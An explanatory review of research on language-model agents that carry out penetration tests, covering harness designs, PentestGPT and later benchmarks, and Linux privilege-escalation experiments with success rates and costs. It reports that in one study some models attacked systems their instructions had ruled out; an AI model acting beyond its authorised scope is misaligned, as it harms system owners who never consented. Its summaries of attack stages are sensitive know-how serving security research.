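# Language-model agents that attack software: what they do and what tests have shown

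## What a penetration test is and how a language model runs one

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, carried out with the owner's permission. Testers look for weaknesses, try to break in through them, and tell the owner what worked so that the owner can fix the problems before a real intruder finds them. The work is slow and requires scarce skills. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to do parts of it, and more recently all of it. These models are programs, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that developers train on huge amounts of text and that respond to text with more text. A model that can run a penetration test can also attack someone who never agreed to one, so government institutes now measure this ability in new models.

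The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a penetration test as security testing "in which assessors mimic real-world attacks" to find ways around the protections of an application, system or network. Testers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, or in the way someone set it up, that let a person do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or series of actions that makes use of a vulnerability, and the payload is the input or code that the attack delivers to the target to produce its effect. A known flaw, or one-day, is a vulnerability that is already public but that some owners have not yet fixed by installing the repair. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it. According to NIST, most tests involve looking for combinations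 of vulnerabilities that give more access than any one of them would alone.

### Who orders a test, and what keeps it legal

Any organisation can order a penetration test, but the UK government's guidance page *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (2024) requires teams that build government services to test them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also approves companies to test public bodies and critical infrastructure, under a scheme described in its *CHECK penetration testing*.

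Permission distinguishes a penetration tester from a criminal. Under section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with the intent of accessing a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The offence does not depend on the technique used or on whether it causes damage, so the same actions can be legal with permission and criminal without it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as published by GovInfo, likewise covers access "without authorization" or beyond what the person's authorisation allows. The US Department of Justice gives some leeway to people who test without permission. In 2022 it directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but warned that calling something research does not excuse, for example, finding flaws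 in devices in order to extort their owners.

Permission also has limits, which the testers and owner agree on in advance as rules of engagement. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) describes these rules as the detailed guidelines and constraints for the test. They set the scope, which is the systems the testers may touch. Under the British guidance, a supplier that owns part of the system must also give explicit consent, and owners should have outside testers agree to stop at once if they disrupt the service. In a covert test, upper management knows about the attack and has approved it, but the organisation's own technical staff do not know it is coming.

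### The stages

In reconnaissance, testers gather information about the target, such as which machines it has, what software they run and who works there. They then look for a vulnerability by comparing this information with lists of known flaws and with their own experience. In exploitation, they try to use the suspected flaw, and success proves that it is real. Privilege escalation means moving from a limited user account to administrator rights on the same machine. Lateral movement means moving from one compromised machine to others on the network. In reporting, the testers describe what they found, rate how serious it is and recommend fixes.

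NIST divides the sequence into four phases (planning, discovery, attack, reporting) and grants that many other groupings are acceptable. More importantly, its scheme loops from attack back to discovery. A successful exploit seldom gives the testers full control. More often it shows them slightly more of the system, and they start looking again from there. The person or model running a test therefore has to keep revising the plan as results come in, over hours or days.

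### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, a program that runs the model's commands, stores its notes and sets its limits. An agent is a language model working in a loop with a harness. The harness sends the model the goal and the history so far, and the model replies with one proposed action. The harness carries out that action, often through a shell, which is a command line for controlling a computer with typed text. It then adds the computer's output to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop ends when the attack succeeds or when the run reaches a limit on time, money, number of actions or tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and a token budget is the maximum number one attempt may use.

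Suppose a library sets up a spare copy of its catalogue computer and asks for a penetration test. The harness gives the model the goal of finding out whether an ordinary staff account can gain control of this machine, without touching any other. The model proposes checking the staff account's permissions, and the harness returns a short list that includes an old backup program. The model proposes reading that program's settings, but access is denied. It then proposes looking for documentation, and the harness returns a note that mentions a second computer where the backups are stored. When the model proposes logging in there, the harness blocks the action because the second computer is out of scope, and adds the refusal to the history like any other result. The model returns to the backup program. A few attempts later, the harness ends the run, either because it detects administrator rights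 or because the model has reached the limit of thirty actions.

Real harnesses are not much more complicated than this. In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) connected GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to a deliberately vulnerable Linux computer with a short script that repeated the loop indefinitely. The script pasted earlier results into each new request until it ran out of room, at about 4,000 tokens. Later designs differ mostly in how they handle this memory limit. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a harness that splits the work between a planner and an executor, both language models. The planner keeps a list of tasks and gives one to a fresh executor. The executor issues commands until the model's output marks the task as complete or it has used up its allotted rounds, and then returns a summary. The harness then discards the executor and its working history, but any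 changes it made to the target remain. The whole harness is 630 lines of code. Happe and Cito observe that elaborate early harnesses have given way to simpler ones as models improved, and they ask whether special harnesses for security work have a future.

Harnesses will probably remain useful for logging what the agent does and blocking what it must not do, because every action passes through them. Prohibiting an action in the model's instructions is less reliable. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes an experiment in which some models attacked systems that their instructions had explicitly ruled out.

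### Three roles for the model

When the model acts only as an adviser, a person describes the situation, the model suggests a step, and the person carries it out on the target and pastes back the result. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested PentestGPT, the best-known early system, this way in *PENTESTGPT*. Such tests measure the combined performance of the person and the model, since a skilled person may correct a mistake in the model's suggestion without noticing.

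As an operator, the model works in the loop just described, using tools and a shell. Nobody has to relay anything between it and the target, so its mistakes now affect the target directly.

When the model acts as a writer, it produces an exploit or a payload, and a person or another program delivers it. This takes a narrower skill than running a whole test, and often a deeper one, because the code has to fit a specific flaw in a specific program. If a harness runs the code and returns the error messages so the model can try again, the model is both writer and operator.

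In practice people move between these roles. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing and sorted the collaboration into four degrees: help with a local detail, delegation of a subtask, joint decisions, and delegation of the whole goal. Happe similarly notes that once the request has grown into "hack system x", little difference remains between a helpful chat and an autonomous agent. Even so, 85% of the people Yu and colleagues surveyed would keep a human involved if models were technically able to do the whole job.

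### Why older automation could not adapt

Automated tools are much older than language models, and testers still rely on them. A vulnerability scanner identifies the software on each machine and compares it with a database of known flaws. Scanning is fast, but NIST points out that a scanner checks only whether a vulnerability might exist, may miss new or obscure ones, and has a high rate of false positives (reported vulnerabilities or successes that are not real). Scripted exploit tools carry out attacks, but only those that someone wrote in advance. If the target responds in a way the author did not foresee, the script stops or continues regardless.

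Some older programs could plan attacks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes ChainReactor, a classical planning program with no language model, which found chains of steps to administrator rights on real cloud machines. But such a planner needs a formal description of the situation and of every available move, and networks change during an attack. For example, a failed login can lock an account, and a clumsy exploit can crash a server. Happe argues that a rule-based system then works from a false picture until someone corrects it, whereas a language model reads the latest output along with everything else and can disregard what no longer fits. A language model can also use a discovery from one setting in another, for instance by noticing a password in an ordinary text file and using it several steps later.

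Happe offers this as informed speculation, and adds another reason for the models' success, which is that much of penetration testing is pattern-matching. Over 90% of the world's thousand largest companies run the same Microsoft system for managing their users, and models are trained on the many step-by-step accounts on the public web of how people broke into similar set-ups. Flexibility also makes agents less predictable than scanners, which do the same thing every time. An agent that Happe describes as capable may find one route in today and a different one, or none, tomorrow.

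### From chat advice to whole networks

Happe recounts that experts surveyed in 2021 on attacks using artificial intelligence did not expect software to find its own way through an organisation's network in the near future. In 2023 models were giving advice in chat windows, and Happe and Cito gave one access to a shell. By 2024 direct access to tools and shells was common, and designers had begun to split the work among several cooperating agents. From 2025 some teams also trained models specifically for this work, rewarding them automatically whenever an attack verifiably succeeded. He and colleagues found 2 papers from 2023 that met their criteria and 37 from 2025. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had completed both of the institute's simulated company networks. In NIST's tests the same year,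 Kimi K3 completed one of the two networks in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's supervision.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

The simplest trials use practice machines, which are deliberately vulnerable computers published for training. They show whether a model can get from first contact to full control of one computer that is known to have a weakness. Capture-the-flag tasks are security puzzles that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. They are easy to score by the hundred, but AISI cautions that even the expert-level ones test skills in isolation. Both kinds suffer from contamination, the presence of a test's solution in the model's training data. Command-line experiments are narrower. They give the model a limited account and a shell, then record what it does and whether it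 gains administrator rights. Exploit-writing tests measure whether the model can turn a flaw into working code.

He and colleagues complain that most benchmarks record only success or failure at the end, so an agent that fails at the last step scores the same as one that never started. Benchmarks that score each stage separately can show where an agent failed. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines built for attack and defence exercises, test whether an agent can combine the stages into an intrusion. AISI notes that its own ranges so far lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so completing one shows what a model can do to a poorly guarded network.

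Authorised tests on live systems are the most realistic, and they pose problems that puzzles leave out. There is no hidden flag to find, and, as Yu and colleagues explain, the tester has to choose what to pursue, judge whether the evidence is good enough to report, and stay within a scope that may cover only part of a connected network. Such tests can show whether an agent's findings are real and useful.

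None of these tests shows what attackers actually do. AI companies and security firms publish reports on criminals and state hackers, but these cover only the cases that somebody noticed. Researchers also test safeguards to find out who can use a model's ability to attack software. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit what users can get a model to do.

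## Trials on practice machines

Before 2023, benchmarks for automated penetration testing covered few kinds of vulnerability and usually scored only the final break-in. Deng and colleagues built a more detailed benchmark from practice machines to measure how much of the work a language model could do. They released it in August 2023 with PentestGPT, the advisory system mentioned earlier, and presented both at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Other researchers have since tested newer models using the system, the machines or both.

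### The first 13 machines

Deng and colleagues took 13 practice machines (seven easy, four medium and two hard) from the platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub. They split the machines' known solutions into 182 sub-tasks, such as finding out which services a machine offers over the network or using a particular vulnerability. Three certified penetration testers independently attacked the machines to check the list, because some machines have more than one valid solution.

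The first models tested were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Bard, then Google's chatbot. All three only gave advice, which experienced testers carried out. The testers were told to follow the model exactly, even when they could see that a command was wrong, and to add no comments. They could, however, adapt a command that the model had written for an older version of a tool, and they operated graphical programs themselves and described the screen in words. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, describe the human's role in PentestGPT more loosely. They say the operator could fix mistakes in the commands, so they do not count the system as fully autonomous. Any such fix would have raised the model's score.

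GPT-4 solved 5 of the 13 machines, Bard solved 2 and GPT-3.5 solved only 1. None solved a hard one. The models were good at routine work, and each completed 9 of the 12 sub-tasks in the standard solutions that involved scanning a machine for open network services. But even GPT-4 completed only 5 of the 18 sub-tasks that involved reading source code, so Deng and colleagues' praise for the models' skill at this seems generous. The models also made 235 recommendations to guess passwords in bulk when this was not part of the solution.

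Deng and colleagues then examined 195 trials to find out what had gone wrong, sometimes recording several causes for one trial. The most common cause was lost context (74 cases), in which the model no longer took account of something it had found earlier. Invalid commands came next, with 55 cases. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the output of a single tool can use up thousands of tokens. When the conversation outgrew the window, early findings dropped out of it. Even before that point, the models gave more weight to the latest part of the conversation. They kept attacking one service until they had nothing left to try there and neglected the others, whereas a human tester considers several possibilities and pursues the most promising.

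### The task tree

PentestGPT is designed to work around these weaknesses without changing the model. It divides the work among three modules, each a separate conversation with the model, roughly as a human team divides work between a lead tester and junior testers.

The reasoning module does the lead tester's job. It keeps a task tree, a plain-text outline that lists the services on the target, with the things to try under each and notes such as completed, failed or to do. When a new result comes in, the module updates the outline. A verification step then checks that only the lowest entries have changed, since a single action should not alter the rest, and sends the outline back for correction if anything else has changed. The module next lists the open tasks, estimates which is most likely to produce progress, and passes that one on.

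The generation module receives the chosen task in a fresh conversation, without the history of the whole test, and turns it into steps and then into commands for the human to type. The parsing module condenses tool output, web pages and source code before they reach the reasoning module. The human can also ask the reasoning module questions or correct the tree by hand.

The tree records the state of the test briefly enough to fit in the model's context window. Deng and colleagues considered using a model with a larger window instead. They thought that even 32,000 tokens, the most GPT-4 then offered, might be too few for a full test, and that the model might still favor recent text.

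PentestGPT's developers removed one module at a time to find out which mattered most. With GPT-4, the full system completed 138 sub-tasks, compared with 115 without the parsing module, 100 without the generation module and 74 without the reasoning module. That last result was worse than GPT-4 with no modules, so the reasoning module contributed the most. But that module both preserves earlier findings and picks the next task. Because the experiment removed both functions together, it cannot show whether PentestGPT did better because it retained more information or because it picked better tasks. Researchers were still arguing about that in 2026.

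### What the 228.6% gain measures

The study's best-known figure is a 228.6% increase in task completion, which compares PentestGPT using GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 working alone. PentestGPT completed 138 of the 182 sub-tasks (76%), while GPT-3.5 completed 42.

| System | Machines solved (of 13) | Sub-tasks completed (of 182) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 42 |
| Bard alone | 2 | 50 |
| GPT-4 alone | 5 | 87 or 95 |
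| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 50 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 8 | 138 |

The comparison also changes both the model and the modules around it. Compared with GPT-4 alone, the gain is 58.6%, the figure He and colleagues list in their survey. That figure uses a count of 87 sub-tasks for GPT-4, but Deng and colleagues also give the count as 95, which would lower the gain to 45%. The modules helped the weaker model only a little, raising its count from 42 sub-tasks to 50.

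Deng and colleagues also tried PentestGPT on ten machines that were then active on HackTheBox, with five attempts at each. They counted a machine as solved if at least one of the five attempts worked, which is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying. In their results, PentestGPT solved five machines, four easy and one medium, though they write in their introduction that it solved four. Only 17 of the 50 attempts succeeded, about a third. The model fees cost $131.50, about $13 per machine. In a set of 21 capture-the-flag tasks from a past competition, the system solved 9 and scored 1,400 points, enough for 24th place among 248 teams.

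### The same machines with newer models

Three years later, several of the same researchers used the 13 machines for another test. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the original PentestGPT and four later systems on newer models and kept the best of three trials. PentestGPT solved 5 machines with GPT-4o and 7 with GPT-5. The GPT-4o result is oddly low, since the 2023 study had reported 8 with the older GPT-4. Part of the reason may be that an expert was at the keyboard in 2023.

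With GPT-5, three of the four other systems also solved 7 or 8 machines, despite quite different designs. The fourth, Cochise, a harness that Happe and Cito built for Windows company networks, solved 4 with every model. Deng and colleagues conclude that most designs, including their own, compensated for the short context windows and poor tool knowledge of 2023 models, and that the advantage shrinks as models improve.

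In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 published systems on 22 web puzzles, using the same underlying model, DeepSeek v3.2, for each. The best system scored 88 points and PentestGPT came last with 18. Two ordinary coding agents, given a command line and a short set of instructions, scored 72 and 69. PentestGPT was at some disadvantage because it was designed for a person to steer, and the researchers instead had an automatic scoring rule pick tasks from its task tree. Still, most of the specialised systems also did worse than the coding agents.

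Deng and colleagues nevertheless think that some kinds of design will stay useful, and they built PentestGPT v2 to demonstrate this. It is a single agent that runs its own commands, has documented interfaces to 38 security tools, and stores its findings outside the conversation. It also estimates how hard each line of attack will be to finish, based on how many steps seem to remain, how strong the evidence is, how much of the context window is in use, and how earlier attempts on that line went. When the estimated difficulty gets too high, it drops that line and switches to another. With extended reasoning and either GPT-5.2 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, v2 solved 12 of the 13 machines. The original design solved 8 with GPT-5.2 and 7 with Claude Opus 4.5, and the best of the other systems solved 9. A typical run on one machine took 42 minutes and cost $4.20.

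By then, walkthroughs of these machines had long been public, and the models may have seen them in training. A live HackTheBox season between May and August 2025 was a better test because it used 13 new machines whose solutions stayed secret until the season ended. Running on the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1, v2 solved all four easy machines, all four medium ones and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the top category, which HackTheBox calls "insane". It placed in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. Memorised walkthroughs cannot explain this result, although the new machines may have resembled old ones.

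### Two versions of PentestGPT side by side

By August 2026 the tool that Deng and colleagues first released ran without a human by default, and the old interactive design remained available as a legacy mode. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) used both versions to measure how much such systems had improved. They ran the legacy version with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model hosted on their university's computers, and the autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8. In the legacy trials a person again typed the commands, without choosing or correcting anything.

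The autonomous version has a different design from v2. One model, the supervisor, picks a task, and another, the executor, carries it out. A controller written in ordinary code sits between them. It checks the plan, enforces the scope and determines what enters the record. It accepts an observation only if the text matches real output word for word, so the model cannot record invented output, though it can still misread real output.

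The targets were three old and well-documented practice machines. Kimi solved the easiest, Metasploitable 2, in all five trials. It failed on the other two, Bob and Tr0ll, for which Lovelace and colleagues had prepared checklists of 14 sub-tasks each. It completed 7 sub-tasks on Bob in a single trial, and 9 and 7 on Tr0ll in two trials. Claude solved every machine in all three standard trials. Its runs cost an average of $0.82 on Metasploitable 2, $3.60 on Tr0ll and $5.99 on Bob, though one run on Bob cost $1.84 and another $10.28. Claude was also much faster, averaging 27 minutes per run on Bob, while Kimi spent 156 minutes on reasoning, not counting the time the human needed to run the commands.

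The perfect record covers only the trials that Lovelace and colleagues counted. They excluded runs that ended because of a crash, a broken target, a usage limit or a refusal. Some of the refusals came before Anthropic had approved the team's access for security research. They also excluded runs that used up their budget of steps while still making progress. Most of these exclusions are sensible for studying the agent's reasoning, but an estimate of how often the system works in practice would have to count at least some of the excluded runs as failures.

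The comparison also cannot show why Claude did better. The two versions differed in the model, the harness, the memory system and the presence of a human, and Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these changes. They ran the open-weight model only in the weaker harness, so the result does not show how good open-weight models are. Each condition had only one to five trials, so small differences in cost or speed are weak evidence. All three machines also have public walkthroughs that the models may have memorised.

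Lovelace and colleagues find the Kimi result more surprising. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so no company is in a position to refuse a user's request. It solved one machine and completed about half the checklist on two more, though completing half the checklist does not give an attacker control of a machine. Kimi K3, a newer relative, completed a whole simulated network in NIST's tests, so open-weight models can now get further than Kimi K2.5 did on those two machines.

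### Lost memory or poor planning

The oldest explanation for why agents stall, dating from 2023 and still popular, is that they lose track of what they have found. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the view that an agent loses early facts over a long interaction and then starts repeating itself aimlessly. Peng and colleagues, whose team read more than 1,500 logs by hand, call poor memory management the primary reason for many systems' failures. One system, for example, kept only the ten latest messages, and on harder puzzles it repeated things it had already tried.

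Another case from Peng and colleagues fits the explanation less well. One system had a note-taking function, and the model often wrote notes, but they found only two runs in which it read them. In one, it used them in the last round to write a summary, and in the other, the notes misled it. Even if this counts as a memory failure, a larger memory would not have fixed it, because the information was available throughout and the model rarely looked it up.

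Lovelace and colleagues tested the memory explanation directly. The autonomous PentestGPT stores everything in a database, but at each step its supervisor receives only a selection, mainly the open tasks, a few recently closed ones and about six recent observations. An early finding can therefore be missing from that selection even though it is still in the database. The researchers added plain notes on everything the agent had already examined, which the supervisor could check before ordering more exploration.

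Claude solved every machine both with and without the notes. On Bob, the notes lowered the average number of decisions from 9.3 to 9.0, and the cost stayed the same to within a cent. On Tr0ll, decisions fell from 9.0 to 6.3. Lovelace and colleagues do not treat this drop as a benefit of the notes, which were meant to prevent repeated exploration. By their strict count, Claude repeated no exploration on any of the three machines, with or without notes, because the attacks were too short for it to lose early findings. Claude did use the notes, including in at least half of its decisions on Bob. The trials show that extra memory does not help an agent that is not forgetting, but they did not test its effect on an agent that does forget.

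The notes seemed more likely to help in the legacy version, where the conversation did lose its older messages, at about the fortieth message. But Lovelace and colleagues tried them there only on Metasploitable 2, which Kimi already solved in two or three rounds, and not on Bob or Tr0ll, where Kimi stalled. On Metasploitable 2, the notes did not reduce the number of rounds and nearly tripled the reasoning time per round, from 99 to 287 seconds.

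Lovelace and colleagues read the transcripts of the three stalled runs. In all three, Kimi had evidence that pointed to a way forward but did not act on it. It fixed on one idea and kept trying small variations. This is their main evidence that the bottleneck is planning, by which they mean choosing a hypothesis, committing to it and dropping it when it fails. One of the three runs is less clear-cut. For about two thirds of it, Kimi went back over ground it had already covered as though the earlier work had never happened, which is what one would expect if the bottleneck were memory. It then recovered a useful clue, misread it, and spent the rest of the run on the misreading. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the final failure to the misreading, and they may be right, but the run might have gone differently if Kimi had not wasted the first two thirds.

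They needed a target with a much longer chain of steps to see the autonomous version fail, so they ran it three times on Enigma, an active HackTheBox machine. These runs used the newer Claude Opus 5 and did not include the notes. All three used up their 60 decisions without getting in, and consisted almost entirely of exploring and testing. Two of the final records contain no exploitation attempts, and the third contains four, all of which failed. The supervisor kept splitting its questions about the same two services into smaller ones. PentestGPT's maintainers had seen the same behaviour on the same machine and called it over-decomposition.

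Lovelace and colleagues take this as further evidence for planning, since no task in these runs repeated an earlier one with the same objective. But the supervisor returned to one of the two services 20 to 25 times per run, and by the later decisions it must have lost access to most of its early findings. It might well then have asked a slightly different question about the same service, which would not count as a repeat. However, new evidence preceded each return, which looks more like endless subdivision than forgetting. Enigma also differed from the other targets in more than length, because walkthroughs of active machines are much harder to find.

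Deng and colleagues studied a larger sample of 200 failed runs, 40 from each of the five systems they had tested. Two researchers classified the runs independently, then resolved their disagreements. In 42% of the runs, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, got a command wrong or did not know enough, problems that better engineering can fix. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but still failed. The most common problem in this second group was forgetting, which accounted for 18% of all failures, followed by committing too early to one line of attack (16%) and balancing exploration and attack poorly (12%). In the remaining 12%, the stages of the attack worked separately but did not join up, sometimes because information was lost between them. Failures on short tasks of one to three steps came mostly from a lack of tools or knowledge, while failures on attacks of five to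 ten steps came mostly from the second group of problems.

By this classification, Kimi stalled because it committed too early to a line of attack, while the agent in the Enigma runs made the opposite mistake and never committed to one. Deng and colleagues say both mistakes occur because agents cannot judge how hard a line of attack will be, and therefore when to persist with it. They argue that forgetting has the same cause, because an agent that does not track how full its context window is cannot act before it loses its early findings. The behaviour of v2 fits their account. On the 13 machines, it explored an average of 7.8 lines of attack and changed course after about 5 steps, compared with 3.2 lines and 12 steps for the original PentestGPT.

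Yet v2 also supplies the best evidence that memory matters. Deng and colleagues added its parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2. With only a command line, the agent solved 8 machines. Adding the tool interfaces raised this to 9, the difficulty estimates to 11 and the memory store to 12. The count varied by about one machine between trials, so the last gain could be chance. On 104 web tasks, however, the memory store raised the success rate from 77% to 85%, well beyond the usual variation of two or three points. Because the memory store was added last, these tests don't show how it would affect an agent without the difficulty estimates.

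The teams probably disagree partly because they studied different systems. Peng and colleagues looked at many harnesses that discarded their history carelessly, and forgetting seriously hurt those agents' performance. The autonomous PentestGPT keeps its whole history and never lost necessary information in its short runs, so its later failures were more likely due to poor judgement. On present evidence, poor planning better explains why a well-built agent stalls, though that evidence comes from only a handful of runs. As the next experiment, Lovelace and colleagues suggest running Enigma again with the notes switched on. They also propose testing on a new machine that has no public walkthrough and trying two or more models in the same harness.

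## Experiments at the Linux and Windows command line

On a practice machine, an agent has to break in before it can try to take control, and many runs end before it gets in. Command-line experiments skip the break-in and start the model with an ordinary user's account on a computer, or with access to a machine inside a company's network. Real intruders often start from the same position, for instance with a password that an employee typed into a fake login page.

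### Twelve Linux machines with one flaw each

Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), in *LLMs as Hackers*, built twelve virtual machines, each a secure copy of Linux with one flaw added. The model received an ordinary user's name and password and succeeded if it became root, the Linux administrator account. Happe and colleagues later revised the study to cover newer models, and a journal accepted it in October 2025.

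Six of the machines exposed the administrator's password or key, or had a password that was easy to guess. Three let the user run a program that should not have had administrator rights. Two ran a scheduled task that the user could tamper with, and one gave the user too much power over containers, which are isolated environments for running software. All of these are configuration mistakes, not bugs in particular software versions. Happe and Cito had earlier interviewed professional testers and found that testers often look for such mistakes by hand, whereas tools usually detect outdated software.

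The harness, hackingBuddyGPT, let the model either run a command or try a username and password. A run ended after 60 rounds. In the standard set-up, every request to the model included the record of earlier commands and their output, cut to fit about 8,000 tokens. In another set-up, the model instead kept a short list of facts about the machine and rewrote it after each command. Happe and colleagues also ran the tests with and without a one-sentence hint.

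| Attacker | Solved without hints (of 12) | Solved with hints (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, list of facts | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, record of commands | 4 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B, record of commands | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, record of commands | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B, record of commands | 0 | 2 |
| Best older automated tool | 2 | not tested |

Llama 3 is a family of open-weight models from Meta. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model.

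Happe and colleagues call GPT-4 Turbo's performance comparable to the professional's, which is fair for its best set-up but not for the standard one. The human figure is also uncertain because it comes from one tester, who had seven years of experience and about five minutes per machine, and could use the internet and download any tool. One of the tester's nine successes is doubtful because the tester recognised a password from an earlier machine, while the model had no memory of earlier machines. For the models, the study reports one result per machine in each set-up, so a difference of one or two machines could be due to chance.

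Happe and colleagues describe their hints as pointing only to a class of flaw. Most do, but the hints for the two scheduled-task machines named the exact file or folder involved, so the model only had to work out how to exploit it. The researchers also tried replacing the human hints with output from an ordinary scanning tool, which the model condensed into three suggestions. This helped much less, raising GPT-4 Turbo's total from four machines to five.

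GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from four machines to eight with the list of facts is relevant to the dispute about memory and planning. The list was shorter than the record, so old findings did not drop out of it. But GPT-4 Turbo also used it to write down ideas for what to try next, and Happe and colleagues credit the improvement to this reflection. Among weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at two machines and Llama 3 70B fell to one, perhaps because a summary helps only if the model can judge what matters.

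Without a summary, GPT-4 Turbo again solved eight machines when Happe and colleagues raised its memory limit to 128,000 tokens. They also doubled the number of rounds, but seven of the eight successes came within the first 60. Only one run used more than 17,000 tokens, so the models of that period needed somewhat more than 8,000 tokens but far fewer than 128,000. Using the summary cost $1.54 per solved machine in July 2025 prices, compared with $11.43 for keeping the long record. The tester's time cost $5.89 per machine at an average salary.

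Like practice machines, the test systems are certain to contain a weakness, so the scores do not measure the chance of taking over a randomly chosen server.

### What the early models got wrong

Happe and colleagues read the logs and found that the models often had the information they needed but did not use it. GPT-3.5 Turbo displayed a file containing the administrator's password several times and even searched the file for that password, but never tried to log in with it. In other runs, the models found database passwords but did not check whether the administrator had reused them, which human testers routinely do.

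All the models also wasted rounds on near-identical commands and ignored error messages. In several cases, a model had the right attack but got a routine detail of the command wrong. The error message pointed to the mistake, but the model moved on to something else.

The scheduled tasks were harder because the attacker had to plant a change, wait for the system to run the task, and then come back. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo altered the right file by round 21. It tried to use the result before the task had run, then spent the remaining 35 rounds investigating unrelated tasks and never tried again. In a run with the hint and the list of facts, it planted a similar change at round 27 and used it at round 59, after a general search of the machine found it. Happe and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 Turbo was following its own plan in such cases or had stumbled on the result.

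Llama 3 8B had trouble even with the required format, which only 30% of its 720 responses followed. The researchers added code that repaired common mistakes, which raised the share to 62%, high enough that the model could have made some progress. But it spent about half of its rounds searching for files, often with long commands whose purpose a professional tester could not work out.

The human tester had almost the opposite weaknesses. The tester issued fewer commands and spent longer reading the results, but struggled to remember the right command and its exact syntax.

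### The same machines with newer models

Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, repeated the tests on the twelve machines with models from 2024. They allowed 40 rounds and three attempts, and counted a machine as solved if any attempt worked. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved five machines without hints and eight with them, hardly better than GPT-4 Turbo in the standard set-up. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, solved one machine each. With additional steps in the harness, two of these models solved eight machines with hints but only two without.

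Probst and colleagues conclude from this that finding the flaw is the main obstacle and exploiting it is easier. The effect of the hints supports this conclusion. They also write that no model searched files for passwords without a hint, although they report that GPT-4o succeeded on one machine where the password was in a text file.

However, Probst and colleagues also report that the small models located the flaw on seven of the twelve machines and then ignored it or failed to exploit it. On one machine, the models' own output listed a program that plainly should not have had administrator rights, but many runs concentrated on ordinary programs in the same list. The researchers count this as a failure of discovery because the model did not recognise what it had found. That definition is reasonable, but it includes much of what other researchers call planning or judgement. Even a correct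 hint could mislead a model. When a hint mentioned "bad" programs, Llama 3.1 8B found the right one but did not use it because it treated the hint as a warning.

The best evidence on current models comes from *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* by Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026). They ran each model ten times on each machine, 120 runs in all, without hints for individual machines. To check for success automatically, they put a random secret in a file that only the administrator could read. The table shows how often each model succeeded within 20 rounds, a third of the original limit.

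| Model | Successful runs within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 therefore succeeded every time at the task GPT-4 Turbo had managed on four to eight machines. The round limits are not quite equivalent, because a model in the newer harness could issue several commands in one round. The limit also affects the ranking. DeepSeek V3.2 looks mediocre at 20 rounds but reached 92.5% by round 60, so its main weakness was speed.

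The models may have seen solutions during training, since the machines have been public for years and *LLMs as Hackers* prints solutions to several of them. This contamination probably does not explain much of the improvement. Probst and colleagues point out that the machines were already public when developers trained the 2024 models, yet the small models among them still scored very badly. Normann and colleagues gave ChainReactor, an older planning program, 30 minutes on each of the twelve machines, and it found a plan for only one.

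### How little hardware is enough

Normann and colleagues made PrivEsc-LLM 4B by further training Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for this task. Their model has four billion parameters and takes up about 8 gigabytes. They ran it on a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory and estimated the cost at a fifth of a cent per successful run, including failed runs. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 18 cents per successful run, 83 times as much. The extra training needed rented data-centre hardware, but they put its cost at $121.

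In the first five rounds, the small model had a higher success rate than Claude Opus 4.7, at 78% against 67%. This lead is less surprising because the small model had trained on the types of flaw found in ten of the twelve test machines, although the training environments used different passwords, files and programs.

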